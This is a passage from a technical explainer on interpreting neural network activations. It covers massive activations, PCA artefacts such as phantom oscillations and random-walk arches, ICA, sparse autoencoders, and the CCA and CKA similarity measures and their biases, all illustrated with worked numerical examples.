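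Massive activations may still be useful to the model. They accompany attention sinks, tokens that draw most of the attention despite carrying little meaning, and a head (one of the parallel units of an attention step) that attends to a sink adds almost nothing to the other tokens. Delisle and Tan cite work in which removing individual weights that generate massive activations severely damaged a model. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced the onset of these activations in six models to a single input channel of one feed-forward step. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasons training produces them as not yet well understood, and suggests a link with resistance to small changes in the input. The large variance is real and the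 model may depend on it, but a direction that hardly changes with the input carries little information about the text.

### What rescaling changes

Scaling each unit to variance 1 helps less than one might expect. In the example with one extreme token in 100, suppose the layer has 4,096 units, ordinary variance is spread evenly over them, and most of the extreme vector lies in a few units. If a tenth of the vector's length is spread over all the units, each unit still gets a value ten times its ordinary standard deviation on that token. This doubles each unit's variance, and the added variance is perfectly correlated across units, so the first component still holds about 50 per cent of the total variance after scaling.

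Dividing each vector by its own length works better here. The extreme tokens become a small cluster no farther out than the other tokens, and their direction's share falls to about 1 per cent. The network's design also gives a reason to do this, because a transformer normalizes each vector before an attention or MLP step uses it. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, LayerNorm. Subtracting the average of a vector's coordinates removes its component along (1, 1, …, 1), and dividing by their standard deviation gives what remains a fixed length. The next step therefore receives almost no direct information about length. Length still has an effect, because each step adds its output to the unnormalized vector, and the same addition turns a long vector less than a short one.

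Dividing activation vectors by their length deletes anything the network stores in the length, and it bends flat data. The points (1, t), with t running from −2 to 2, lie on a straight line, but after the division they lie on an arc of a circle, so the linear dimension rises from 1 to 2. A flat two-dimensional cloud around the origin collapses onto a circle, so its intrinsic dimension falls from 2 to 1.

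Another option is to discard the longest vectors. For Qwen3-8B-Base, Delisle and Tan removed every vector longer than a chosen multiple of the median length. At layer 7, multiples of 5, 10 and 20 all removed 0.8 per cent of the tokens and cut the first component's share from 99.7 to 2.9 per cent. At layer 30, a multiple of 10 cut the share from 75 to 8 per cent, but a multiple of 20 removed no tokens. A cutoff that works at one layer may therefore fail at another, which would create a false jump in a profile across layers.

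Before choosing any of these, researchers can quickly check whether vector length is distorting PCA. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) correlated the first component's scores with vector length at one layer of Gemma 3 4B, then repeated PCA on the vectors rescaled to length 1. If the correlation is high and the repeated analysis looks different, the original first component mostly reflected length. The same check is useful when comparing networks with CKA, since long vectors can dominate that score too.

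### Five features in two dimensions

Even with no outliers, covariance can fail to reveal what a layer stores. Suppose a layer has two units and stores five features in superposition, along directions 72 degrees apart:

wₖ = (cos 72k°, sin 72k°), for k = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

Each feature is independently on, with value 1, for 5 per cent of inputs, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features that are on. The variance of one feature is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The covariance matrix adds up the contributions of all five:

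C = 0.0475 × Σ wₖwₖᵀ.

The squared cosines of the five angles are 1, 0.095, 0.655, 0.655 and 0.095, which add up to 2.5. The squared sines also add up to 2.5, and the products of sine and cosine sum to zero. So C is 0.119 times the identity matrix, and the variance is the same in every direction. PCA therefore returns an arbitrary pair of perpendicular axes, and a second sample would give a different pair. The participation ratio is 2, and the five features cannot be detected from the spectrum.

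The features are still usable because they are sparse. In this example, 77 per cent of inputs have no features on, 20 per cent have exactly one, and about 2 per cent have two or more. A later unit can detect feature 0 by taking the dot product of the activation vector with w₀, subtracting 0.31 and applying ReLU. If feature 0 alone is on, the result is 0.69. If any other feature alone is on, the dot product is 0.31 or −0.81 and the result is 0. The unit can make a mistake only when two or more features are on. For example, if both neighbours of feature 0 are on and feature 0 is off, the unit outputs 0.31 instead of 0.

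Unequal variances help PCA only a little. If feature 0 had twice the variance of the others, the first component would lie along w₀, but the second would have to be perpendicular to it, and no feature lies in that direction.

### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for structure that covariance misses. It assumes that each activation vector is a weighted sum of fixed directions, and that the weights are statistically independent and not Gaussian. A sum of independent quantities is usually closer to Gaussian than the quantities themselves, so a direction along which the data look least Gaussian is a candidate for a single feature.

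Excess kurtosis is a common measure of non-Gaussianity. It is the average fourth power of the centred scores divided by the square of their variance, minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian and large for a quantity that is usually near its mean and occasionally far from it. A feature that is on for 5 per cent of inputs has an excess kurtosis of about 15.

Consider again two independent features of equal variance whose directions are 60 degrees apart, which PCA mixes equally. ICA first whitens the data by dividing each principal component's scores by their standard deviation. The cloud then has variance 1 in all directions, and the two features, whatever angle separated them before, lie at right angles. All that remains is to find the right rotation. Along a direction at angle θ from one feature, the excess kurtosis is

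κ (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ),

where κ is the value for a single feature. The principal components lie at 45 degrees, which gives κ/2, or about 7.5 if each feature is on for 5 per cent of inputs. Turning the axes until the value reaches its maximum of 15 recovers both features. For Gaussian features κ is 0 at every angle, so the method has nothing to maximize and can recover at most one of them.

ICA assumes that features are independent, but features in a language model often depend on each other, as mentions of Paris and of France do. ICA also returns no more directions than there are units, so it cannot list all the features in superposition. In the five-feature layer, the fourth powers of the five cosines add up to 15/8 whichever way the axes point, so the excess kurtosis is about 4.5 in every direction. The cloud is clearly not Gaussian, but a method based on kurtosis cannot distinguish one axis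 from another. That requires statistics involving fifth or higher powers.

*ICA Lens* (2026) applied independent component analysis (ICA) to activations from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, after rescaling each activation vector. Scores along random directions were close to Gaussian. Directions from sparse autoencoders had higher excess kurtosis, and ICA's directions had the highest. The ICA result shows mainly that the fitting worked, because ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions. The result for random directions is more informative, because a random direction mixes many features and its scores can look Gaussian even when the features do not. A researcher who tests a layer along random directions may therefore wrongly conclude that covariance fully describes it.

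### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike ICA, a sparse autoencoder can learn more directions than the layer has units, and it assumes that only a few features are active at once, not that they are independent. Delisle and Tan mostly used a design with four times as many directions as units. Its encoder computes a nonnegative coefficient for each direction and keeps the 64 largest. The decoder multiplies each of these coefficients by its direction and adds the results. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the squared reconstruction error.

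On the five-feature layer, an autoencoder with the right five directions and one coefficient per input could perfectly rebuild 90 per cent of the inputs that have any feature on. One principal component would capture half the variance. PCA with two coefficients would rebuild every input perfectly, so the five true directions have an advantage only because the number of coefficients is limited. That advantage would disappear if the features were on half the time. Training the autoencoder also does not reveal that there are five features, because the researcher chooses how many directions it returns, and it would return the same number if trained on a Gaussian surrogate.

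Massive activations mislead sparse autoencoders in two ways. Suppose the first component holds a share w₁ of the variance. Then the share that the autoencoder fails to explain is

w₁ × (unexplained share of the first component) + (1 − w₁) × (unexplained share of the rest).

If the first component holds 99.9 per cent of the variance (w₁ = 0.999) and the autoencoder rebuilds it almost perfectly, it can miss a third of the remaining variance while the fraction of total variance explained falls by only 0.0003. Delisle and Tan found this in Qwen-2.5-7B, where their autoencoders explained 99.96 per cent of the variance overall but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the first component.

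The other problem is that the features that look most important can change when an autoencoder is retrained from different random weights. When GPT-2 features were ranked by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions, about 47 of the top 50 had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. This happens because different features can produce the same vector. For example, an autoencoder can produce a vector of length 10 from one feature in that direction with a coefficient of 10, or from two features 45 degrees to either side with coefficients of 7.07, whose sideways parts cancel. Both are exact, and a limit on the number of nonzero coefficients easily allows either. Penalizing the sum of the coefficients favours the single feature, since 10 is less than 14.1. Adding such a penalty in GPT-2 raised the proportion of top features with a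 match from 6 to 95 per cent.

Subtracting the first component before training and adding it back afterwards also worked, raising the proportion from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent in the affected models. But over the whole list, only 44 to 68 per cent of features had a match in another run, with or without the correction. Sparsity narrows the choice of directions but does not fully determine it, so a list from a single run is weak evidence about which features a layer contains. Barez and colleagues point out that older sparse coding methods such as K-SVD, which alternates between choosing coefficients and updating directions, sometimes find better lists than autoencoders do, although autoencoders process new activations faster.

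### Where means and covariances are enough

Before training, a Gaussian description can be accurate. A unit computes a weighted sum of many activations before it applies its nonlinear function, and sums of many terms with independent random weights tend towards a Gaussian. Philipp (2021), in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient*, proves that in a wide, fully connected layer with random weights, each unit's values over the data have a Gaussian distribution, with a mean that varies randomly from unit to unit. Fischer, René and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*, show how fast the distribution approaches a Gaussian as the number of inputs to the layer, N, grows. They use cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with the mean and covariance. For a Gaussian, all the later cumulants are zero. In the layer, the cumulant of order n shrinks like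 N^(1 − n/2), so with 4,096 inputs the third-order cumulant shrinks by a factor of 64 and the fourth-order by a factor of 4,096.

These results describe the weighted sums. Applying ReLU makes the distribution non-Gaussian again, with a spike at zero, and the next layer's weighted sums bring it back towards a Gaussian. The Gaussian approximation is therefore better for a layer recorded before its nonlinear function than after it.

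The Gaussian approximation can still hold after training. Fischer and colleagues tracked means and covariances through trained, fully connected networks that classified handwritten digits or solved a version of the XOR problem, in which the class depends on whether two inputs agree. These two statistics accounted for most of the processing in the internal layers, but the input layer also drew on higher-order statistics of the data. When they built a data set whose classes differed only in statistics of third order and above, the network had to extract those statistics in the input layer.

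Part of the explanation lies in the training objective. For networks trained on mean squared error, the average loss is

Σₜ p(t) × (total variance of the outputs for class t + |mean output for class t − target for t|²),

where p(t) is the proportion of inputs in class t. No higher statistic of the output appears. Language models usually train on cross-entropy instead, which depends on the whole distribution of the outputs, so this argument does not carry over to them.

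The finding also supports ordinary PCA less than it might seem to, because Fischer and colleagues used a separate mean and covariance for each class, whereas PCA on a whole layer merges the classes into one covariance matrix. Ten Gaussian clusters together do not form a Gaussian distribution, as the four points on the axes show. When the classes are known, computing a covariance for each one keeps information that the merged matrix loses, and a Gaussian description is much more likely to hold within a class than across the whole layer.

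## Wave patterns that principal components produce from smooth data

Covariance does not depend on the order of the inputs, but many inputs have a natural order, such as months, years, numbers and positions in a text. So do the layers of a network and the steps of its training. Researchers often plot principal component scores along such an order and find waves, arches and loops, which can appear even when nothing in the network oscillates.

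### An arch from units that only switch on

Suppose a layer has three units, and each input in a series of four switches on one more of them:

| Input | Activations | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0) | −0.85 | 0.35 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 0) | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| 4 | (1, 1, 1) | 0.85 | 0.35 |

The first component accounts for 68 per cent of the variance, and its scores rise steadily. The second accounts for 20 per cent, and its scores fall and then recover, so plotting one against the other gives an arch. The second component is unit 3 minus unit 1, divided by √2, so its score drops when unit 1 switches on and recovers when unit 3 does, even though no unit's activation ever falls. The drop could easily be misread as a sign that the layer tracks something that dips in the middle of the series.

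These scores are points on cosine waves. For n inputs of this kind, the score of input t on component k is proportional to cos(πk(t − ½)/n). Scores on the first component form half a wave, and scores on the second form a whole wave. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the second score is a quadratic function of the first, so the arch is part of a parabola. Researchers also call this shape a horseshoe, especially when the ends curl inwards.

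### Why smoothness produces waves

PCA can start from a table of similarities between inputs instead of a table of covariances between units. The entry for inputs s and t is the dot product of their centred activation vectors. Each eigenvector of this table gives the inputs' scores on one principal component, up to a scale factor.

If the inputs are evenly spaced round a ring, as months are, and the similarity of two inputs depends only on the distance u between them, each entry can be written g(u), with g(u) = g(−u). Multiplying the table by a wave cos(ωt) that fits the ring a whole number of times gives, at position s,

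Σ g(u) cos(ω(s + u)) = cos(ωs) Σ g(u) cos(ωu) − sin(ωs) Σ g(u) sin(ωu).

The last sum is zero because its terms at u and −u cancel. This leaves the original wave multiplied by Σ g(u) cos(ωu), so the wave is an eigenvector with that sum as its eigenvalue. The sine wave of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue, so waves come in pairs, and plotting the two waves in a pair against each other gives a circle. In smooth data, g(u) falls off gradually, so slow waves have the largest eigenvalues. For these waves, cos(ωu) stays close to 1 wherever g(u) is large, while for fast waves the positive and negative terms mostly cancel.

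On a line with two ends, the components are only approximately waves, and they don't come in pairs of equal frequency. The leading components are usually close to half a wave, one wave and one and a half waves, which gives arches instead of circles. The ring result also extends to grids. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) relates the components to Fourier waves for physical systems whose statistics are the same everywhere on a lattice of any dimension.

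Shinn named the effect in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). According to Dyer and Kording's *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Shinn applied PCA and obtained oscillating components both from smooth signals and from brief signals shifted in time or space. Dyer and Kording add that very different data sets can have the same principal components, and illustrate this with a Gaussian cloud, a cloud made of several Gaussians and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

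The effect of shifts is clearest when every unit responds with the same bump, z(t), at slightly different times. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* writes the response of unit i as aᵢz(t + τᵢ), where aᵢ is its strength and τᵢ its small shift. This is approximately

aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t).

The derivative z′ is positive while the bump rises and negative while it falls, so it looks like one cycle of a wave. A single signal therefore produces a second component, and larger shifts produce a third that resembles the second derivative. The paper reports both patterns in recordings from a working-memory task and describes them as likely artefacts of pooling neurons from different sessions. Researchers record all of an artificial network's units at once, so such shifts would have to come from the units themselves.

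### Random walks

Smoothness need not come from any meaningful structure in the data. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a point that takes random steps, each independent of the last and with an average of zero. When the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, any two steps are almost at right angles, so the walk is a long version of the four-input example. As the number of steps grows, component k's share of the variance tends to

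6/(π²k²).

The first principal component of the random walk holds 61 per cent of the variance and the second holds 15 per cent, even though the walk has no preferred direction. Simulated walks of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted waves. The result also holds when the steps favour some directions over others, as long as they vary in many more directions than there are steps.

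Measures of linear dimension give low values for such a walk. A walk of 1,000 steps spans 1,000 dimensions, but six principal components hold 90 per cent of its variance, and its participation ratio is about 2.5. A low value for an ordered series is therefore weak evidence that the process uses only a few directions.

Adding a constant drift to the random walk makes the first component follow the drift and leaves the others behaving as before. If the point instead moves a fraction α of the way towards a fixed centre before each random step, the components are still waves, but the slow waves no longer dominate the variance once the walk is long. At α = 1, the positions are independent samples, and the variance is on average the same along every component.

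A common way to visualize training is to record all of a network's weights at many moments and plot their first two principal components. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein did this for a linear model trained on small photographs and for the image classifier ResNet-50, and in both cases the spectrum resembled that of a random walk with drift. A smooth curve in such a plot is therefore poor evidence of anything more specific, though the resemblance does not show that training is random.

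The result applies to activations only when they form a sequence in which each vector is the previous one plus a change, as in the residual stream from layer to layer. A residual stream with 32 layers and 4,096 units has far more dimensions than steps, so an arch should appear if successive updates are roughly perpendicular and similar in size. The result does not apply to a single layer's activations for a collection of unordered inputs. An arch also should not appear when a researcher pools many inputs whose vectors take unrelated paths through the layers.

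*the purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes plots of activations by layer being interpreted as showing two behaviours, one that grows with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers and then fades. A random walk produces the same pair of curves. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), which applies PCA to transformers' outputs at successive stages of training, warns that turning points in these plots need not reflect meaningful signals and should be supported by independent evidence. The turning points may still be meaningful. One commenter on the LessWrong post conjectures that when a process develops in stages, PCA tends to place the turning point at the midpoint of that development, which can differ from the midpoint in time, but says the proof is unfinished.

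A simple check is to repeat the analysis on fewer layers. In a random walk, the second score turns halfway through the layers analysed, so the turn comes near layer 16 with all 32 layers and near layer 10 with only the first 20. A turn caused by an event at layer 16 should stay near layer 16 in both analyses.

### Months, years and the night sky

Circles and rippled curves in language models fit the same mathematics. Karkada and colleagues start from a matrix that compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. Simple word-embedding models learn vectors whose dot products approximate this matrix. If the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the interval between them, so does the similarity of their vectors, and the principal components must be waves. Years lie on a line with two ends, so their components are single waves of rising frequency. Plotting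 any two of these components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the path traced by two oscillations at right angles. The faster waves are the "ripples" that other researchers noticed in curves for years and numbers.

The proof covers word-embedding models. For large language models, the evidence is that the shapes match. The shapes are also surprisingly robust. In embeddings of moderate dimension, the months kept their arrangement even after Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentions two months. They attribute this to the many other words whose frequency depends on the time of year.

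*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* measured how closely the months fit the theory. The average co-occurrence at each interval accounted for 87 per cent of the variation among individual pairs. In the first four components, the months' positions matched the predicted circles with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, against 0.35 when the month labels were shuffled.

The paper also revises an earlier finding that language models place stars and other celestial objects on a sphere. On a sphere, the counterparts of sine waves are spherical harmonics, which come in groups of 3, 5, 7 and so on. Only the group of three forms an ordinary sphere. The reanalysis found the first three groups, 15 components in all, in five of seven models, although a position in the sky needs only two coordinates. Word vectors trained on just four astronomy books also placed the objects roughly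 correctly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55 to their true positions.

These plots support the claim that the representation varies smoothly with the month, the year or the position in the sky, but they do not show that the network computes with waves. In a layer of twelve units, for example, each unit might respond most strongly to its own month and less to months further away. No unit's response would be a sine wave, and later layers could determine the month directly from the most active unit, but PCA would still return a circle and higher-frequency waves. A PCA plot cannot confirm that a network uses circular features, though interventions have confirmed this for some networks.

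Karkada and colleagues used a linear probe to decode the year from the wave components, and each faster wave they included improved the resolution. This shows that the vectors contain the year, but any smooth curve that never crosses itself would contain it too, so the probe can't show whether the waves reflect anything more than smoothness.

Smoothness dominates the leading components in some models but not in others. In *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026), the leading components of image models trained to fill in hidden patches depended strongly on where a patch lay in the image. Models trained in other ways, such as DINO, did not show this. Patches have positions in both kinds of model, so the difference must come from training.

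### When the pattern is not a phantom

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) shows the principal components of the vectors that one network uses to represent numbers. The network was trained on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. As the numbers run through their range, the first two components complete 35 cycles, the third and fourth complete 8, and the fifth completes 25. Plotting two components against each other gives a circle if they have the same frequency, but not otherwise. Smoothness alone would rank the slowest waves first, so it cannot explain why the waves with 35 cycles come first here.

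In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) use a similar argument to defend their findings against the objection that the patterns are phantom oscillations. They trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as binding energy, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The vectors for these numbers formed a helix in the first three principal components.

As part of their defence, they projected a layer's activations onto the first k components, set the rest to zero and ran the remaining layers on the result. A relatively small number of components recovered most of the accuracy. This is good evidence that the components contain what the network needs, but phantom waves could give the same result, because the projection depends only on the subspace the components span. Any other set of axes for that subspace would produce identical network output.

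Their other argument is stronger. In phantom oscillations, each component has its own frequency, and slower waves hold more variance. The vectors for proton numbers show a split between odd and even numbers. This pattern reverses at every step, making it the fastest wave possible, so it would hold the least variance if it came only from smoothness. The split also has a plausible physical basis, because the standard formula for nuclear binding energy includes a term for the pairing of particles.

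Kitouni and colleagues also fitted a helix to the vectors and changed its shape. Lengthening the helix shifted the predictions by a constant, and widening it sharpened their downward arcs. This connects the helix to the output more directly than a plot does, although they chose the part of the projection that looked most like a helix.

### Controls

Shuffling is the easiest control, but what it tests depends on what the researcher shuffles. Reordering the rows of the activation matrix changes no eigenvalue, because PCA does not use their order. Shuffling the labels, as in the test on months, shows whether positions in the plot are related to the calendar, but any smooth representation passes that test. A commenter on *the purposeful drunkard* suggests resampling the data to break its correlations and comparing the eigenvalues. If this means shuffling each unit's activations separately, a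 random walk would pass easily, because the shuffle also destroys the smoothness.

A better comparison uses artificial data that are as smooth as the real data. *A generalized scaling law reveals synchrony-driven reorganization of brain dynamics* describes a common method, phase randomization. For a hidden layer, a researcher would write each unit's activations along the order as a sum of waves, keep each wave's amplitude, randomize its starting point, and add the waves back together. The result has the same power spectrum and therefore the same smoothness. *Data-driven denoising in spinal cord fMRI with principal component analysis* used a refinement of this method to make 500 artificial data sets and compared their eigenvalues with the real ones to decide how many components to keep. The Gaussian surrogate used for VGG-16 would not work here, because its points are drawn independently and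 so are not smooth along the order.

Phase randomization preserves each unit's power spectrum, including any real rhythm, so it can test whether units act together but not whether they oscillate, a limitation that matters for helices. A test for rhythm should use artificial data from a process with no preferred period, such as a random walk with a pull towards the centre, fitted to how quickly similarity falls off in the real data. Phase randomization also treats the series as a ring. If its two ends differ greatly, this creates a false jump where they meet.

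Held-out data can expose phantom waves only if the researcher holds out the right part. *Developmental maturation of millimeter-scale functional networks across brain areas* found components in a random half of its activity patterns and measured their variance in the other half. This guards against components that fit noise in one sample, but it does not expose phantom waves, because in an ordered series both halves contain neighbouring points and are equally smooth.

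Holding out the end of the series is a more demanding test. In the four-input example, if a fifth and a sixth input each switch on one further unit, continuing the waves would predict scores of 0.35 and −0.35 for the sixth input. Its actual scores are the same as the fourth input's, 0.85 and 0.35, because the new steps are perpendicular to all the data used to fit the components. If the representation really followed a circle, the later inputs would continue around it.

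## Correlations between units and between networks

Principal components and intrinsic dimension describe a single layer. To find out whether two networks, or two layers of one network, represent their inputs in the same way, researchers record both layers' activations for the same inputs and look for correlations between the two sets.

### Matching units

Suppose that a second network has a layer with two units, a and b. For inputs A to D, unit a gives 7, 5, 7 and 5, and unit b gives 0, 0, 2 and 4. These are their correlations with the units of the three-unit layer:

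| | Unit a | Unit b |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Unit 3 | 1 | −0.30 |

This table is the cross-correlation matrix. Its (i, j) entry is the correlation, over the inputs, between unit i of one layer and unit j of the other.

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) used this matrix to pair units in two ways. Semi-matching gives each unit in the first network its most correlated partner in the second, and several units may share a partner, as units 1 and 2 share b here. Matching allows each unit only one partner and maximizes the sum of the correlations, so units 1 and 2 cannot both have b. Li and colleagues often found that matching gave much less correlated pairs than semi-matching. They suggest that one network may use six units for a group of features, such as faces, where the other uses five, which leaves the sixth unit with a poor match.

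Four trained versions of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights had almost identical accuracies, between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent, but many of their units had no counterpart in another network. In the first convolutional layer, 17 per cent of one network's units had no correlation above 0.5 with any unit in another. The figures for the next four layers were 37, 63, 92 and 75 per cent.

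A unit with no match in the other network may still correspond to a combination of several units there. Li and colleagues tested this by predicting each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 units predicted each target nearly as well as all 256 did. In the third to fifth layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty. The networks may represent different things in those layers, or the fitting may have failed, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

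Choosing the best partner from many candidates also requires many inputs. With 50 inputs and 4,096 unrelated candidates, the best correlation would be nearly 0.5 by chance alone. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by using the whole ImageNet validation set.

### Dependence without correlation

Correlation measures how well a straight line relates two units, so it can be zero even when one unit determines the other. If x is symmetric about zero, the covariance of x and x² is the average of x³, which is zero because positive and negative values cancel. Similarly, the angle t determines both coordinates of a point on a circle, cos t and sin t, but they are uncorrelated because their product averages to zero over a full turn.

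Li and colleagues checked for such cases by repeating the matching with mutual information, which measures any statistical dependence between two units. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same. This supports using correlation for the strongest pairs in the early layers, but it is weak evidence about the deeper layers, where most units had no good partner.

Combining units doesn't always reveal the dependence either. Let one layer output (cos t, sin t) and another output (cos 2t, sin 2t). All four cross-correlations are zero, so any weighted sum of the first layer's units is uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the second's. The first layer determines the second completely, but every method based on linear correlation gives a similarity of zero.

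### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares two whole layers. It finds the weighted sum of one layer's units and the weighted sum of the other's that correlate most strongly. It then finds the next most correlated pair, requiring each sum to be uncorrelated with the earlier sums from its own layer, and continues until one layer has no such sums left. The correlations within these pairs are the canonical correlations, ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ …, which researchers often average into one score.

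Uriot and Izzo (2020), in *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment*, explain how to compute them. If C_A and C_B are the two layers' covariance matrices and C_AB is the table of covariances between them, the canonical correlations are the singular values of

C_A^(−1/2) C_AB C_B^(−1/2).

The outer factors whiten each layer, as ICA does. The calculation leaves out any direction in which a covariance matrix has an eigenvalue of zero. In the small example, the canonical correlations are 1 and 0.95. The first is 1 because unit a follows unit 3 exactly.

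CCA whitens each layer, which removes differences in scale and correlations between its units. Its results therefore stay the same under any invertible linear change to a layer, such as rotation, stretching or mixing units. But whitening also discards how much variance each direction holds, so a direction with a millionth of the variance counts as much as the largest principal component, even if it contains only noise.

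CCA also needs far more inputs than units. With a thousand inputs, two layers of 4,096 units will normally each span all 999 available dimensions, so some weighted sum of either layer's units can reproduce any pattern over the inputs. All 999 canonical correlations are then exactly 1, even if the networks have nothing in common. For two unrelated layers of N units each, measured on P inputs with P larger than N, the squared canonical correlations average N/(P − 1). With 4,096 units, reducing that average to 0.1 takes about 41,000 inputs.

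Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces both problems by running PCA on each layer first and applying CCA only to the leading components. But it then gives full weight to a component just above the cutoff and ignores one just below it. The score also now depends on the scale of the units, because scale affects which components PCA keeps. Uriot and Izzo used CCA to align the units of two networks before combining their weights, and found that the results depended on how many components they kept. An alternative to SVCCA, which penalizes large coefficients in CCA's weighted sums of units, was not sensitive to the strength of the penalty.

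### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith and others introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) to neural network research in 2019. If X and Y are the two centred activation matrices, linear CKA is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. There is an equivalent calculation that is easier to picture. For each layer, make a table of the dot products between all pairs of centred activation vectors, then treat the two tables as long vectors and take their cosine similarity. The score is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if every cross-correlation is zero.

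Linear CKA does not change when the cloud is shifted, rotated or reflected, when the units are reordered, or when all activations are multiplied by the same number. Unlike CCA, it can change when the cloud is stretched in only some directions. In the small example, multiplying unit a's activations by 10 lowers CKA from 0.81 to 0.22, while the canonical correlations stay the same.

To see how the spectrum enters, let λᵢ and μⱼ be the two layers' eigenvalues, and let rᵢⱼ be the correlation between the scores on component i of one layer and component j of the other. Then

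CKA = Σ λᵢ μⱼ rᵢⱼ² / √(Σ λᵢ² × Σ μⱼ²).

Each squared correlation is weighted by the product of two eigenvalues, so the largest components dominate. Without those weights, the sum in the numerator would equal the sum of the squared canonical correlations.

The difference between CKA and CCA can be extreme. Suppose that each of two layers has one eigenvalue of 100 and ninety-nine of 1, and that the layers agree perfectly on some components and are uncorrelated on the rest:

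| Components on which the layers agree | Share of variance | CKA | Average squared canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first only | 50% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| The other ninety-nine | 50% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

A single input can also change CKA substantially. Suppose that 1,000 inputs have equal variance in 100 directions, and that a second layer is an exact copy except that one input has moved along a new direction. If that input moves ten times the typical distance from the centre, the CKA between the layers falls from 1 to 0.71. At thirty times, it falls to 0.12. An outlier unit or a massive activation can also lower CKA, but if it appears in both networks for the same inputs, it pushes CKA towards 1.

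Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, trained small networks on five arithmetic tasks with increasing pressure towards sparse weights. The CKA between the hidden layers and the output rose from 0.418 to 0.619, which they interpret as closer alignment between the two. Over the same range, the entropy of the spectrum fell from 3.28 to 2.28, so fewer directions held most of the variance. CKA could therefore have risen because the layers aligned along a few dominant directions, with no change in the others.

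### Testing the scores against what networks do

Ding and others (2021) proposed testing whether similarity scores respond to changes that affect a network's behaviour, such as the accuracy of a linear probe, but not to other changes. One of the changes they examined was deleting principal components. This is a hard test for CKA, as its formula shows. In the layer with one eigenvalue of 100 and ninety-nine of 1, deleting the ninety-nine smaller components removes half the variance and any information that only those components held, yet CKA with the original layer is still 0.995.

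CKA can also fail in the opposite way. Davari and others (2023) studied ways to change it while leaving a network's behaviour largely intact. In the example of the single moved input, CKA can fall to 0.12 without any change in the output if the next layer gives no weight to the new direction.

Moving a scale factor between a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights also changes CKA, even though the network's output stays the same. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) applied rescalings like this to three pretrained image classifiers, and all eight similarity measures that returned a value were affected to some degree. Ordinary CCA would not be affected, but Kornblith and others had rejected it because it stays unchanged under every invertible linear transformation.

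How much this matters in practice depends on how the networks were trained. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of linear autoencoders, which compress their input and rebuild it using only weighted sums. Both networks were trained on the same data, from independent random weights, by an idealized form of gradient descent. They can both reach the best possible solution and compute the same output, but the CKA between their hidden layers is almost surely below 1. More data does not close the gap, but weight decay, a common penalty on the squares of the weights, does. In a single ReLU unit, for example, a scale factor can be divided between the incoming and outgoing weights in many ways, but only one makes the sum of squares smallest. Several of the theory's predictions failed on trained networks that did not meet its assumptions, however, so weight decay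 does not guarantee that CKA values are comparable.

### Scores that unrelated networks get by chance

CKA is biased upwards when there are few inputs. Shuffling the inputs of one network, so that each activation vector is paired with the wrong input, destroys any real relationship between the networks. The average CKA after shuffling is still

√(PR_A × PR_B) / (P − 1),

where PR_A and PR_B are the layers' measured participation ratios and P is the number of inputs. Shi and colleagues describe this as a classical result for an older statistic that coincides with linear CKA. With 1,000 inputs, the earlier layer of 4,096 independent units had a measured ratio of about 804, so two unrelated layers of that kind would have a CKA of about 0.8.

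As with the participation ratio, the bias comes from pairing each input with itself, which makes the two tables of dot products look alike even when the inputs do not correspond. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) proposes a debiased version of CKA. Shi and colleagues show that it averages exactly zero after shuffling, with a standard deviation of √(2/(P(P − 3))) for P inputs, or about 0.0014 for 1,000 inputs.

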